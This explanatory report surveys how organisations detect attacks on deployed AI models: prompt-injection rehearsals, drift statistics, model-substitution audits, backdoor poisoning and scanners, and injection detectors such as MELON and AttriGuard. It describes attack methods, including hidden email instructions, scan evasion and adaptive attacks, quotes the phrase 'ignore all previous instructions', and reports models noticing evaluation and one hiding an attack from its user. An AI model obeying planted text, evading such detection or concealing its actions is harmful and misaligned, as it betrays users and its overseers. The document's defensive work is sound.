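Many organisations build products on a model that another company runs, and each company sees only part of the system. The provider can inspect the model's internal activity and notice the same attack against many customers, but it can't tell whether a refund was correct or what a customer's software did with an answer. The customer knows its users, documents and tools, but has little insight into the model.

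CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness and built-in safeguards, and customers responsible for detecting incidents in their own applications. Customers therefore have to do much of the detection with limited information. For example, a model's written reasoning might help an investigator learn why it obeyed a planted instruction, but Gruber and Hilgert found that providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return only summaries of that reasoning. The summaries were often informative, at least for the Gemini model the study used, but a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer.

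A customer can log all inputs, outputs and tool calls without the provider's help by sending every request through one gateway that it controls. The contract can cover the rest, including notice of model updates, how long the provider keeps its records, and whom to contact in an emergency. A customer could also run an open model on its own hardware, which gives it access to the model's internals, but it would then have to secure and maintain the whole system. The provider can return a request identifier and the exact model version with every answer so that the two companies can match their records.

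None of this covers employees' use of AI services through personal accounts, which workshop participants described to Rao and colleagues as an obstacle. The employer may have no record of those conversations.

A customer who buys a finished assistant depends heavily on the vendor's log, which may be wrong. In July 2025, an employee of the security training company Pistachio found that Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log recording the access if the user asked it not to link to the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that the employee noticed the missing entries by chance while generating log entries to test a product. A researcher at another company, Zenity, had reported the problem a year earlier.

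Microsoft fixed the fault that August but, according to Pistachio, had no plans to notify customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) examined the records after the fix and found that they listed the files Copilot had consulted. Customers' earlier logs may still have gaps, so an investigator relying on them could wrongly conclude that nobody had used Copilot to open a particular file.

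### What practitioners said was missing

NIST held its three workshops in April and May 2025, with participants from more than 10 federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. Rao and colleagues combined their comments with a review of 87 papers. The resulting findings are expert opinion and do not measure how common each problem is, and AI systems have changed a great deal since then. But many of the gaps Rao and colleagues describe are organisational, and better models do not close them.

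Participants lacked agreed standards for monitoring and often did not know what to measure. Some had no baseline for normal performance and no threshold at which a change should trigger a review. Logs were scattered across many machines and services, which made it hard to follow a task from start to finish. Others said their organisations collected usage data without thinking enough about what it meant, or did not know whether to report a model's bad behaviour as a security vulnerability or as something else. Cost was also a barrier, especially for agents that work on long tasks.

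One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". An alarm is of little use without a plan, because the person who receives it may not know whether to investigate, wait or call someone. For each kind of alarm, the organisation should write down who responds, how quickly, and which records to copy before anyone restarts the system. It should also decide who may switch off a tool or a model outside working hours. CoSAI's sample plan makes an incident commander accountable for taking a model offline and assigns the task to an engineer.

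### Rehearsing an attack

CoSAI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, practical drills that measure response times, and simulated attacks. A simulated attack tests the system, the logs and the staff together. For the email assistant, a tester could send a message with hidden text telling it to forward a dummy document to an outside address the organisation controls. The test should use accounts without real customer data, and afterwards the tester should remove anything the agent saved to memory. The test material needs to look realistic, since Rao and colleagues note that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them.

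The team should record what happened at each stage. In an invented example, it plants 60 test attacks:

| Stage | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Tester planted the text | 60 |
| Text reached the model | 48 |
| Assistant obeyed | 12 |
| A detector or a person raised an alarm | 9 |

The assistant obeyed in 12 of the 48 tests that reached it, or 25%. Dividing by all 60 tests would give 20%, which understates how often the assistant obeys an attack that reaches it. The organisation noticed nine of the 12 successful attacks, or 75%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 47% to 91%. It should report the time to each alarm alongside the number of attacks that nobody noticed. A median of 40 minutes for the nine detected attacks would leave out the three that the organisation still hadn't noticed when the test ended.

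If a model resists most attacks, the team will have few effects to detect. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, one attempt in 31 succeeded. At that rate, a team would need about 310 attempts to get ten successes. The team can save time by causing the effect directly, with a script that uses the assistant's account to send the dummy document. This tests the logs, alarms and staff, but not the model's resistance.

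*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* shows how badly a test can go wrong when no one checks that each attack reached the model. The faulty software that produced the 62.8% success rate for Llama 3.1 8B planted an attack only if a description of the attack's location matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it planted nothing, gave no warning and still counted the test. As a result, 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the test environment.

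The software also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if it did so for the user's legitimate task. Animesh Shaw's study scored the same 258 recorded runs with this method and with one that also checked the arguments of each call. The attack success rate was 21.7% with the first method and 1.2% with the second. Many test tasks also referred to files that did not exist, and the software attributed the resulting errors to the defences. One clue was that a system with no defences appeared to block legitimate work. The old software had saved only overall percentages, so nobody could find these faults from its results.

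Shaw's replacement will not start if the planted text has no valid location or is somewhere the agent would never read during the task. It defines success by a tool call and its arguments, such as an email to the attacker's address, and saves a full record of every run. It also checks that the model can use tools at all. One small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, failed all ten simple tool tasks, so a low attack success rate would not have been evidence that it was secure.

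The corrected figure of 0% for Llama also calls for caution. None of the 41 attacks that reached the model succeeded, but the true rate could still be about 7%, and Shaw did not adapt the attacks to the model as a determined attacker would. Shaw therefore presents the result as a correction of the earlier figure, not as evidence that the model is safe.

The study tested a defence for GPT-5.6 Terra, the leading model that hid the one successful attack from the user. A second model reviewed its tool calls, blocking 6% of the legitimate ones and missing the only malicious one it reviewed. A rehearsal should therefore record separately whether the agent disclosed what it had done, whether a detector raised an alarm and whether a person noticed.

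## Detecting that a model's outputs have shifted

After real data poisoning or tampering, unlike in a rehearsal, the organisation may not know what the attack was or when it happened, and each answer may look right on its own. But the model may answer differently from before, and an operator can detect this by comparing the model's current outputs with trusted ones.

A shift in a model's outputs does not prove that an attack occurred. CoSAI classifies drift (a change over time in a system's inputs or outputs) as a performance failure and data poisoning as a security problem, but the operator may see the same fall in accuracy from either.

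### Rerunning a reference set

A reference set is a fixed set of inputs with known good answers. For a shop's assistant, it might hold 500 questions about refunds, deliveries and products, and some requests the assistant should refuse. The operator runs the set on a version it trusts, saves the answers, and repeats the run every day and after every update. An ordinary program can check simple facts in the answers, such as the 30-day returns limit. A person or a judge model has to mark the rest, and judges make errors.

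The score varies by chance. If the assistant normally gets 95% of 500 questions right, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 500), or about 1 percentage point. A 3-point drop is about three standard errors and would happen by chance only once in several hundred runs. A 1-point drop would happen by chance in about one run in six, so it is weak evidence that the outputs have shifted.

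The number of questions needed to detect a given drop is

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the normal accuracy and p₁ is the accuracy after the drop. The value z₁ sets the false-alarm rate and is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. The value z₂ sets the power, the chance of detecting a real drop, and is 0.84 for 80%. With a normal accuracy of 95%, the formula gives:

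| Drop to detect | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 3 points | about 380 |
| 2 points | about 820 |
| 1 point | about 3,100 |
| 0.5 points | about 12,100 |

These figures hold only if the operator knows the normal accuracy exactly. If the 95% came from a single earlier run on different questions, detecting a 1-point drop would take about 6,400 questions in each run.

The formula also treats every answer as an independent draw. But a model gets many of the same questions right every time, so its score on a fixed set usually varies less than the formula implies. The operator could measure the actual variation by running the set 20 times on the trusted version.

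A reference set can only detect changes on the topics its questions cover. If fake reviews have made the assistant favour one brand of headphones, questions about refunds will not reveal it. The set should stay secret, because an attacker who has read it can ensure that the tampered model still answers those questions correctly. Replacing some questions every few months limits the damage from a leak, provided the old and new sets overlap for a while so that the scores remain comparable.

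### Comparing with an older version on the same traffic

Live requests are far more varied than any reference set, but they change with the season and the news. In December, the shop's customers ask more about delivery dates, so the assistant's answers change even though the model has not. An operator can remove this effect by sending the same sample of live requests to the current version and a trusted older one and comparing their answers, since a change in what customers ask affects both versions.

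The two versions' answers will sometimes differ by chance, so the operator first needs to know how often the older version's answers differ between runs. Suppose two runs of the older version on 1,000 requests give materially different answers to 4% of them, while the current version's answers differ materially from the older version's on 7%. The gap is about three standard errors, so the current version has probably changed. Staff can then read the 70 requests on which the two versions' answers differed instead of all 1,000.

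Pairing answers by question also makes a reference set more sensitive. Suppose that out of 500 questions, the current version gets 12 wrong that the older one got right, and 2 right that the older one got wrong, for a net drop of 2 percentage points. If the versions were equally good, each of those 14 questions would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability of a split at least this bad for the current version would be 0.6%. If only the overall scores were compared, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 percentage points, so the same drop could easily be due to chance.

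Running two versions of a model doubles the computation for the sampled requests. If the model is an agent, the older version also needs simulated tools so that it doesn't repeat actions such as sending emails. If both versions read the same document store, a planted document can make both state the same wrong dose of a medicine. Giving the older version an earlier copy of the documents avoids this, but only if the copy predates the attack. A customer who rents a model may lose access to the older version when the provider retires it, leaving only saved outputs for comparison.

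### Testing whether two sets of outputs differ

Saved outputs can still show whether the mix of answers has changed. Suppose the shop's assistant recommended brands A, B and C 70, 20 and 10 times in 100 conversations last month, and 50, 35 and 15 times in 100 conversations this week. If nothing had changed, the expected counts for each period would be the averages of the two, 60, 27.5 and 12.5. Pearson's chi-squared statistic adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over all six counts, which gives 8.4. With three categories, chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 1.5% of the time.

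Poisoned reviews might have changed the brands' shares, but a price cut or a stock shortage could have the same effect. In a very busy service, even trivial changes become statistically significant. With a million outputs a day, a rise from 20.0% to 20.2% in one brand's share is about three and a half standard errors. The operator therefore needs to decide in advance how large a change has to be to matter. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift among the open challenges of monitoring.

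Repeated testing creates false alarms too. A daily test at the 5% significance level raises about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) when nothing has changed. Lowering the level to 0.1% cuts this to about one every three years, but detecting a 1-point drop with 80% power then takes about 7,600 questions a day instead of 3,100.

### Accumulating small deviations

A small drop that lasts is easier to detect by adding up the evidence from many days. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, suggest it as a possible improvement for monitoring language models. For an error rate, the formula is

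Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

- Sₜ is the running total on day t, starting from S₀ = 0.
- xₜ is the error rate measured on day t.
- μ₀ is the normal error rate.
- k is the allowance, an excess that the operator is willing to ignore each day. A common choice is half the shift it wants to detect.
- h is the total that triggers an alarm.

Taking the maximum with 0 stops a run of good days from building up a credit that would hide a later decline.

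Suppose the operator runs 500 questions a day, with a normal error rate of 5%, and wants to detect a lasting rise of 1 point. It sets k to 0.5 and h to 5, both in percentage points. An invented run of nine days looks like this:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (%) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Running total | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.1 |

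The total passes 5 on day nine, although no single day would have triggered a test at the 5% level, which needs an error rate above about 6.6%. With these settings, a lasting 1-point rise triggers an alarm after about 10 days on average, and customers receive the worse answers until then. False alarms come roughly once every two or three years.

If the operator recalculates the baseline μ₀ every month from recent results, an attacker who changes the model slowly can escape detection, because each month's damage becomes part of the baseline. It is safer to take μ₀ from a period the operator trusts and to change it only after someone has investigated why the error rate moved. Even then, a lasting rise in the error rate of less than k will usually not build up enough to trigger an alarm.

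### How three faults escaped Anthropic's evaluations

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a case in which a model's answers became worse for weeks with no attacker involved. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began misrouting about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how it spread requests across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of people who used the coding tool Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted.

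Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. In the other, a change to Anthropic's code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration.

| Fault | Began | Anthropic's fix | Time until fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5 | September 4, reaching all of Anthropic's own platform by September 16 | 30 days |
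| Corrupted characters | August 25 | September 2 | 8 days |
| Missing likely words | August 25 or 26 (the account gives both) | September 4 for Claude Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Claude Opus 3 | 9–10 days for Haiku, 17–18 for Opus |

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small groups first, but these checks did not expose the problem. Users began reporting it in early August, but their first complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual ones, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month. Anthropic says the delay occurred because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which kept its test scores up, because the faults had different symptoms on different hardware, and because privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

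The size of the first fault also explains much of the difficulty in detecting it. Anthropic doesn't report how often misrouting made a right answer wrong, but if it did so in one in five misrouted requests, 0.8% misrouting would have lowered average accuracy by 0.16 percentage points. Detecting a drop that small would take about 115,000 questions. At 16% misrouting, accuracy would have dropped by 3.2 points, which a 500-question test would usually detect.

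But it would do so only if the test questions took the same route as customers' requests. Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems for this reason. Its routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. An outside tester who sent every reference question in one conversation might therefore have reached only healthy servers. It is better to start a new session for each question.

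Nobody was trying to hide these faults. An attacker with similar access could have chosen a subtler effect than Thai characters in an English answer, so a deliberate change could last longer than a month.

### Testing which model a provider serves

A provider may update a rented model without notice or replace it with one that is cheaper to run. A dishonest reseller could also supply a model with hidden harmful behaviour. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the company xAI blamed rogue employees for two of three incidents in 2025 in which its Grok chatbot ran with altered instructions.

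Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison between two sets of answers, one from the provider and one from a source the customer trusts. Their measure of the difference, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the provider's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token, or word piece. Suppose two answers to the same prompt match at 60% of positions when they come from the same source, but at only 50% when they come from different sources. The MMD is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both sources served the same model, the MMD would be close to 0. To see how large an MMD chance could produce, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates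 it each time.

With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that the researchers had compressed or watermarked. It also detected a model that had received a small amount of extra training on code, even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that the outputs of 11 differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had released.

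An audit that costs a dollar becomes expensive when it is repeated every hour for hundreds of services. A cheaper method uses log probabilities, which some providers return and which show how likely the model considered each possible next token. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities over time. At GPT-4.1's price, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 for model equality testing, and the method could detect a single step of extra training. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes across 189 services. They could not confirm these changes, and report that two providers did not reply and two would not share details. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, returned log probabilities.

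A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the reply. It searches for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. Even with the randomness setting at its minimum, the model sometimes replies with one and sometimes with the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the replies disappears. The researchers checked 53 services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

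Such sensitive tests also react to new hardware or software, so an alarm from one is a reason to run a fuller test. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, and a chi-squared test compares the choices with those from the official service. An audit of 250 requests costs less than five cents, and it told the two models apart in nearly all of the 240 pairings of 16 models, including pairings within the same family. But a provider that serves the right model with different settings can fail the test. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a method that separates these cases better, with an estimated substitution of 0.53 for a different model and 0.04 for a small change in the randomness setting.

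A provider trying to avoid detection would replace the advertised model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each reply would be if it had come from the advertised model. It corrects for settings that shift all the replies together and counts the replies that still look very unusual. With 200 requests, 10% of them substituted, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution in 13 of 16 test cases. On 26 honest services, its false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%.

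In the same setting, neither model equality testing nor the rank-based uniformity test, a 2025 method, ever detected a 10% substitution. *DiFR* (2025) describes the rank-based test as checking where a provider's reply ranks against about 100 replies from a local copy of the model. API-TAIL failed completely in one case, when the substitute was an earlier release of the same model from the developer's own platform. It also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, so a customer can't use it to audit Claude or GPT.

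For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares a model's choices among several tools rather than the text it writes. A provider can evade all these tests by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the genuine model. Mixing the prompts into ordinary traffic makes them harder to recognise.

Model substitution is common enough in the grey market to justify testing for it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied unofficial resellers that offer access to leading models where the official service is expensive or unavailable. Of 24 model services from three popular resellers, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, accuracy for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. A reference set of a few dozen questions would have been enough to detect a difference that large.

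### Why averages miss a backdoor

A backdoor that is rarely triggered barely changes any average measure of a model's outputs. Suppose the trigger appears in one request in 100,000 and always produces a harmful answer. Average accuracy would fall by about 0.001 percentage points, and detecting that drop would take about 3 billion graded answers. A service with a million requests a day would still produce about 10 harmful answers every day. A random sample of 500 requests would have a 0.5% chance of including a request with the trigger, and a reference set written by staff would almost certainly have none.

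Breaking the results down by subject helps when the harm is concentrated in a subject that someone thought to track. If one product accounts for one request in 200 and poisoning raises the error rate on it from 5% to 50%, the overall error rate rises by only about 0.2 percentage points, but 100 questions about that product would make the problem obvious. Testing more subjects also produces more false alarms. Daily tests at the 5% level on 200 products would raise about 10 a day. A breakdown by product doesn't help when the harm is triggered by a secret phrase that could appear in a request about anything.

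An attacker may need few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 of these documents, but not when it included 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

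These results suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues also found that the number mattered more when they poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so that the trigger made it comply. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, the model behaved normally without the trigger and even with similar-looking phrases, so a tester who guessed a nearly correct phrase would not have detected the attack.

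Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and all these models are small by current standards, so the study does not show that 250 documents would be enough to make a leading model steal data. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had inserted it.

### Scanning a model for backdoors

Since ordinary use is unlikely to reveal a trigger, several methods from 2026 look for it in the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models whose weights are public. Language models tend to memorise some of their training data, so the scanner has the model generate text freely, which may reproduce pieces of the poisoned examples, and looks for phrases that recur. It then tests whether each phrase changes the model's outputs and internal attention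 in the way a trigger would.

According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, which matters to a company that screens hundreds of downloads. The scanner recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of the six models with backdoors that produce insecure code, which varies from case to case. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

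The scanner may fail if the poisoned examples don't appear in the text the model generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tested this on a model whose backdoor responds to messages that express an obsession with a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. A trigger like this, which depends on a message's meaning, also has no fixed phrase for a scanner to find.

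Another approach is to examine the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by the traces that later training left in the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But an attacker who knew which layers the scan uses could keep the backdoor out of them and fill them with noise, which cut the scan's success rate to 0 of 16. In the eight models where those layers were filled with random noise of matching size, the backdoor still worked every time.

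*TokenScanner* (2026) tests the whole vocabulary to find backdoors in small add-on files that change an image generator's style or subject. It raised no false alarms in groups of 120 harmless add-ons with the same training settings as the poisoned ones. Fragments of the trigger and words with similar meanings often activated the backdoor, so the scan doesn't need to find the exact phrase. In the language-switching test, by contrast, similar-looking phrases had little effect. This difference suggests that the way an attacker trains a backdoor affects how easily a tester can find its trigger by chance.

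AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* notes that Microsoft's scanner does not repair a model, so the main remedy after a positive scan is to discard the model. The scanner also needs access to the model's weights, so a customer who rents a model has to ask the provider to run the scan.

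## Detecting that an agent was steered by planted instructions

Unlike a backdoor, a planted instruction leaves the model unchanged. An agent that obeyed a malicious email this morning may handle its next thousand tasks normally. Comparing this week's outputs with last week's would probably miss the attack, so a detector has to judge each task separately.

A detector can look for signs that the agent read a planted instruction or for signs that it acted on one, and a detector that is good at the first may be poor at the second. Gupta and Tembey cite a method called BASIS, whose detector of planted instructions had an AUROC of 1.000 on six models. When the same score was used to separate attacks that worked from those that failed, the AUROC was only 0.707. A detector trained on which attacks had worked reached 0.953.

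### Reading the model's internal activity

A language model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Components called attention heads control how much each token's numbers draw on those of earlier tokens. Anyone who runs the model can record this activity before the reply begins, which leaves time to stop an agent before it acts.

Gupta and Tembey, whose Qwen scores for PIShield and Attention Tracker appeared earlier, compared five methods that use this activity:

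- **PIShield** looks for a planted instruction in the numbers for the last token of the prompt at one layer.
- **J-Lens**, based on a technique from Anthropic, translates internal activity into words the model might go on to use, such as "fake", "injection" or "fraud". A classifier trained on clean and attacked prompts then scores the result.
- **Attention Tracker** compares the attention on the user's task with the attention on the outside content.
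- **Role Confusion** measures how closely the model's representation of the outside content resembles that of the operator's own instructions.
- **The exposure probe**, from Dong and colleagues, reads the model's state just before it replies. It learned to predict whether an agent's latest tool result contained a planted instruction.

Attention Tracker's score is 1 minus the average of T / (T + U) across selected attention heads, where T is a head's attention on the user's task and U is its attention on the outside content. If T is 0.06 and U is 0.02 in every head, the score is 0.25. If an attack reverses the two values, the score rises to 0.75.

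The tests used the same 1,000 harmless prompts on the Qwen model and a second open model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. An attack counted as successful only if the reply substantially carried out the planted request, so quoting, translating or refusing it did not count. Of the 2,000 attacks on each model, 569 succeeded on Gemma and 800 on Qwen. The table gives each method's AUROC against the harmless prompts.

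| Method | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

On both models, PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones, while the other three methods showed the opposite pattern. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and J-Lens respond to signs that the model has recognised an attack. An email that says "ignore all previous instructions" produces strong signs, and recognising the attack also helps the model refuse. A planted request that reads like routine office procedure may produce weaker signs and be more likely to work.

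Attention Tracker instead responds to the planted text's influence on the model's reply. To carry out a planted request, the model has to draw on the planted text, so its attention moves there even if it has not recognised an attack. On Qwen, Attention Tracker's average score was 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for failed ones, while PIShield's was 0.594 for successful attacks and 0.856 for failed ones.

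This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The exposure probe, like PIShield, was trained only to detect whether an instruction was present, yet it did better on successful attacks. A model that recognizes a planted instruction also does not always refuse it. In Dong and colleagues' own study of a smaller Qwen model, their probe flagged 634 turns that contained a planted instruction, and in 47% of these the model explicitly noted the risk but did not act defensively. Successful and failed attacks may also have differed in wording, length or source, which could explain part of the pattern.

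Attention Tracker would also flag some attacks that the model had resisted, because its scores for failed attacks were above chance.

The results may not carry over to a working agent. Gupta and Tembey judged written replies to single prompts, not tool calls in long tasks, and adapted several methods to fit one prompt format. They also strengthened some failed attacks until they worked, so the success rates don't show how often the original attacks would succeed. Attention Tracker needs the full attention weights, which the fastest software for running models does not expose.

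### Running the agent again

A customer without access to the model's internals can still check for hijacking by running the agent a second time with a different task. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the idea that a hijacked agent's next action depends on the planted text and hardly at all on the user's request. Before a proposed tool call runs, the MELON system gives the same model everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the user's task with the neutral task of summarising the content and carrying out any instructions in it. If the second run proposes much the same call as the first, MELON raises an alarm.

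Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarize the inbox, and a planted email contains an instruction to forward a month of messages. In the second run, the assistant will probably propose forwarding them, because it has been told to follow any instructions it finds. MELON stops the assistant if it also proposes this in the first run, because the calls then match. If it only writes the summary in the first run, the calls don't match and MELON raises no alarm. The comparison therefore distinguishes successful attacks from resisted ones. An alarm on every tool call in the second run would also interrupt agents that had ignored the attack.

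The first run may finish part of the user's task before it starts the attacker's, so MELON keeps all calls from the second run and compares each new call from the first run with the whole list. It compares calls by meaning rather than exact wording, and for emails it compares only the recipients. It also ignores the text that accompanies the calls. When Zhu and colleagues included that text, the success rate of one type of attack rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

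On AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated agents for banking, travel, team messaging and office work, MELON cut the average attack success rate against GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%. But when there was no attack, the agent completed only 68% of its users' tasks with MELON, compared with 80% without it. MELON also roughly doubles the number of model calls, although the two runs can take place at the same time, which limits the delay.

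MELON raised false alarms on nine harmless tasks (9.28%). In each, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues reasonably argue that such requests are real security risks, but the agent would still be unable to work through a to-do list that a user keeps online.

Of 66 attacks that MELON missed, 73% were meant to change what the agent told the user, for example to persuade the user to make an expensive purchase. These attacks needed no tool call, so there was nothing to compare. In another 15%, the second run called a tool to fetch information that the first run already had, so their calls differed. In the rest, the agent made up either the information or a tool.

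The paper's title calls the defence provable, but the proof covers a version that needs more compute because it repeats the second run with *n* different neutral tasks and averages the similarity scores. If harmless calls have an expected similarity of μ and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2*n*(θ − μ)²). With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and *n* = 100, this is exp(−8), or about 0.03%. The bound assumes that the runs make independent errors, which is doubtful when one model reads the same text each time. A similar bound for missed attacks fails if an attacker finds wording that makes the two runs behave differently.

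*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the user's task unchanged and rewrites the outside content, keeping the facts but removing the commands. A helper model turns structured data into plain sentences and commands into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent." The agent then chooses its next step again, with its earlier actions held fixed so that the two runs do not diverge by chance.

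AttriGuard blocks the call if the rerun does not use the same tool, and allows it if the rerun makes an identical call. If the tool is the same but the details differ, a judge model decides whether the original call fits the user's task. In the email example, the rewritten message only reports that someone wants the messages forwarded. An assistant asked only for a summary has no reason to forward them, so the rerun does not make the forwarding call and AttriGuard blocks the original one.

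On AgentDojo, AttriGuard cut the success rate of four standard attacks to 0% on all four models tested. Average running time rose from 11 to 32 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14 to 41 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B. AttriGuard interfered little with most harmless work, but with Llama the share of travel tasks completed fell by about 20%. Those tasks take up to 18 tool calls, and each call is another chance for the two runs to differ without any attack.

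Standard attacks are a weak test because they are not designed to beat a particular defence. He et al. therefore built an automated attacker with information about how each defence worked and which calls it blocked, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. With Gemini, the attacker eventually succeeded in 82% of cases against MELON and 6.6% against AttriGuard. The AttriGuard figure represents only four cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 16%.

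All the attacks that beat AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there. Visiting the site looked like a sensible way to help the user, so the agent also visited it in the rerun. He and colleagues also left out attacks that work only through text and tasks in which the user leaves a decision to outside content, so the 0% figure does not cover them.

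A later test, reported in *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), showed that evidence about what influenced an agent's action does not settle whether the action was allowed. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay Alice without supplying the account number. The agent looks the number up, so the payment depends on outside content even though the user authorised it. The payment would also depend on outside content if planted text changed the recipient to Mallory, which the user did not authorise.

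Researchers built 24 pairs of cases in which the authorised action was the same, but one detail came from the user's request in one case and from a legitimate tool in the other. They scored how much the action depended on outside content, using a measure similar to one in an existing defence. Getting the detail from the tool moved the score towards values that indicate an attack in all 24 pairs, with both models used to calculate it. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with an unauthorised one. With the threshold set so that no authorised action raised an alarm, the score caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with one model and 18 of 48 with the other.

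AttriGuard did poorly on the same cases. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones in 240 trials of each, a difference that could be due to chance. It probably did poorly because it passes any call identical to one in the rerun without further review. That happened to 57.5% of unauthorised actions and only 29.2% of authorised ones. Ahad and colleagues designed the cases to be difficult, with authorised and unauthorised actions that used the same tool, so these rates do not predict AttriGuard's performance in ordinary use. But a thief would have an obvious reason to try this kind of attack, using the agent's authorised payment tool to send money to the wrong person.

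### Reading the record of a task

A detector that reads only the log can work with any model, including one that the customer rents, and can examine tasks from months ago. Pinjari and Saint-Germain designed DriftNet to do this. It reads the recorded steps of a task, along with a list of the user's contacts, and gives both a verdict on the whole task and a label for each step:

- **Benign:** the step serves the user's task.
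- **Injection point:** the step returned content with a planted instruction that the agent later followed.
- **Hijacked:** the agent's action served the attacker.
- **Failed injection:** the step returned a planted instruction that the agent refused.

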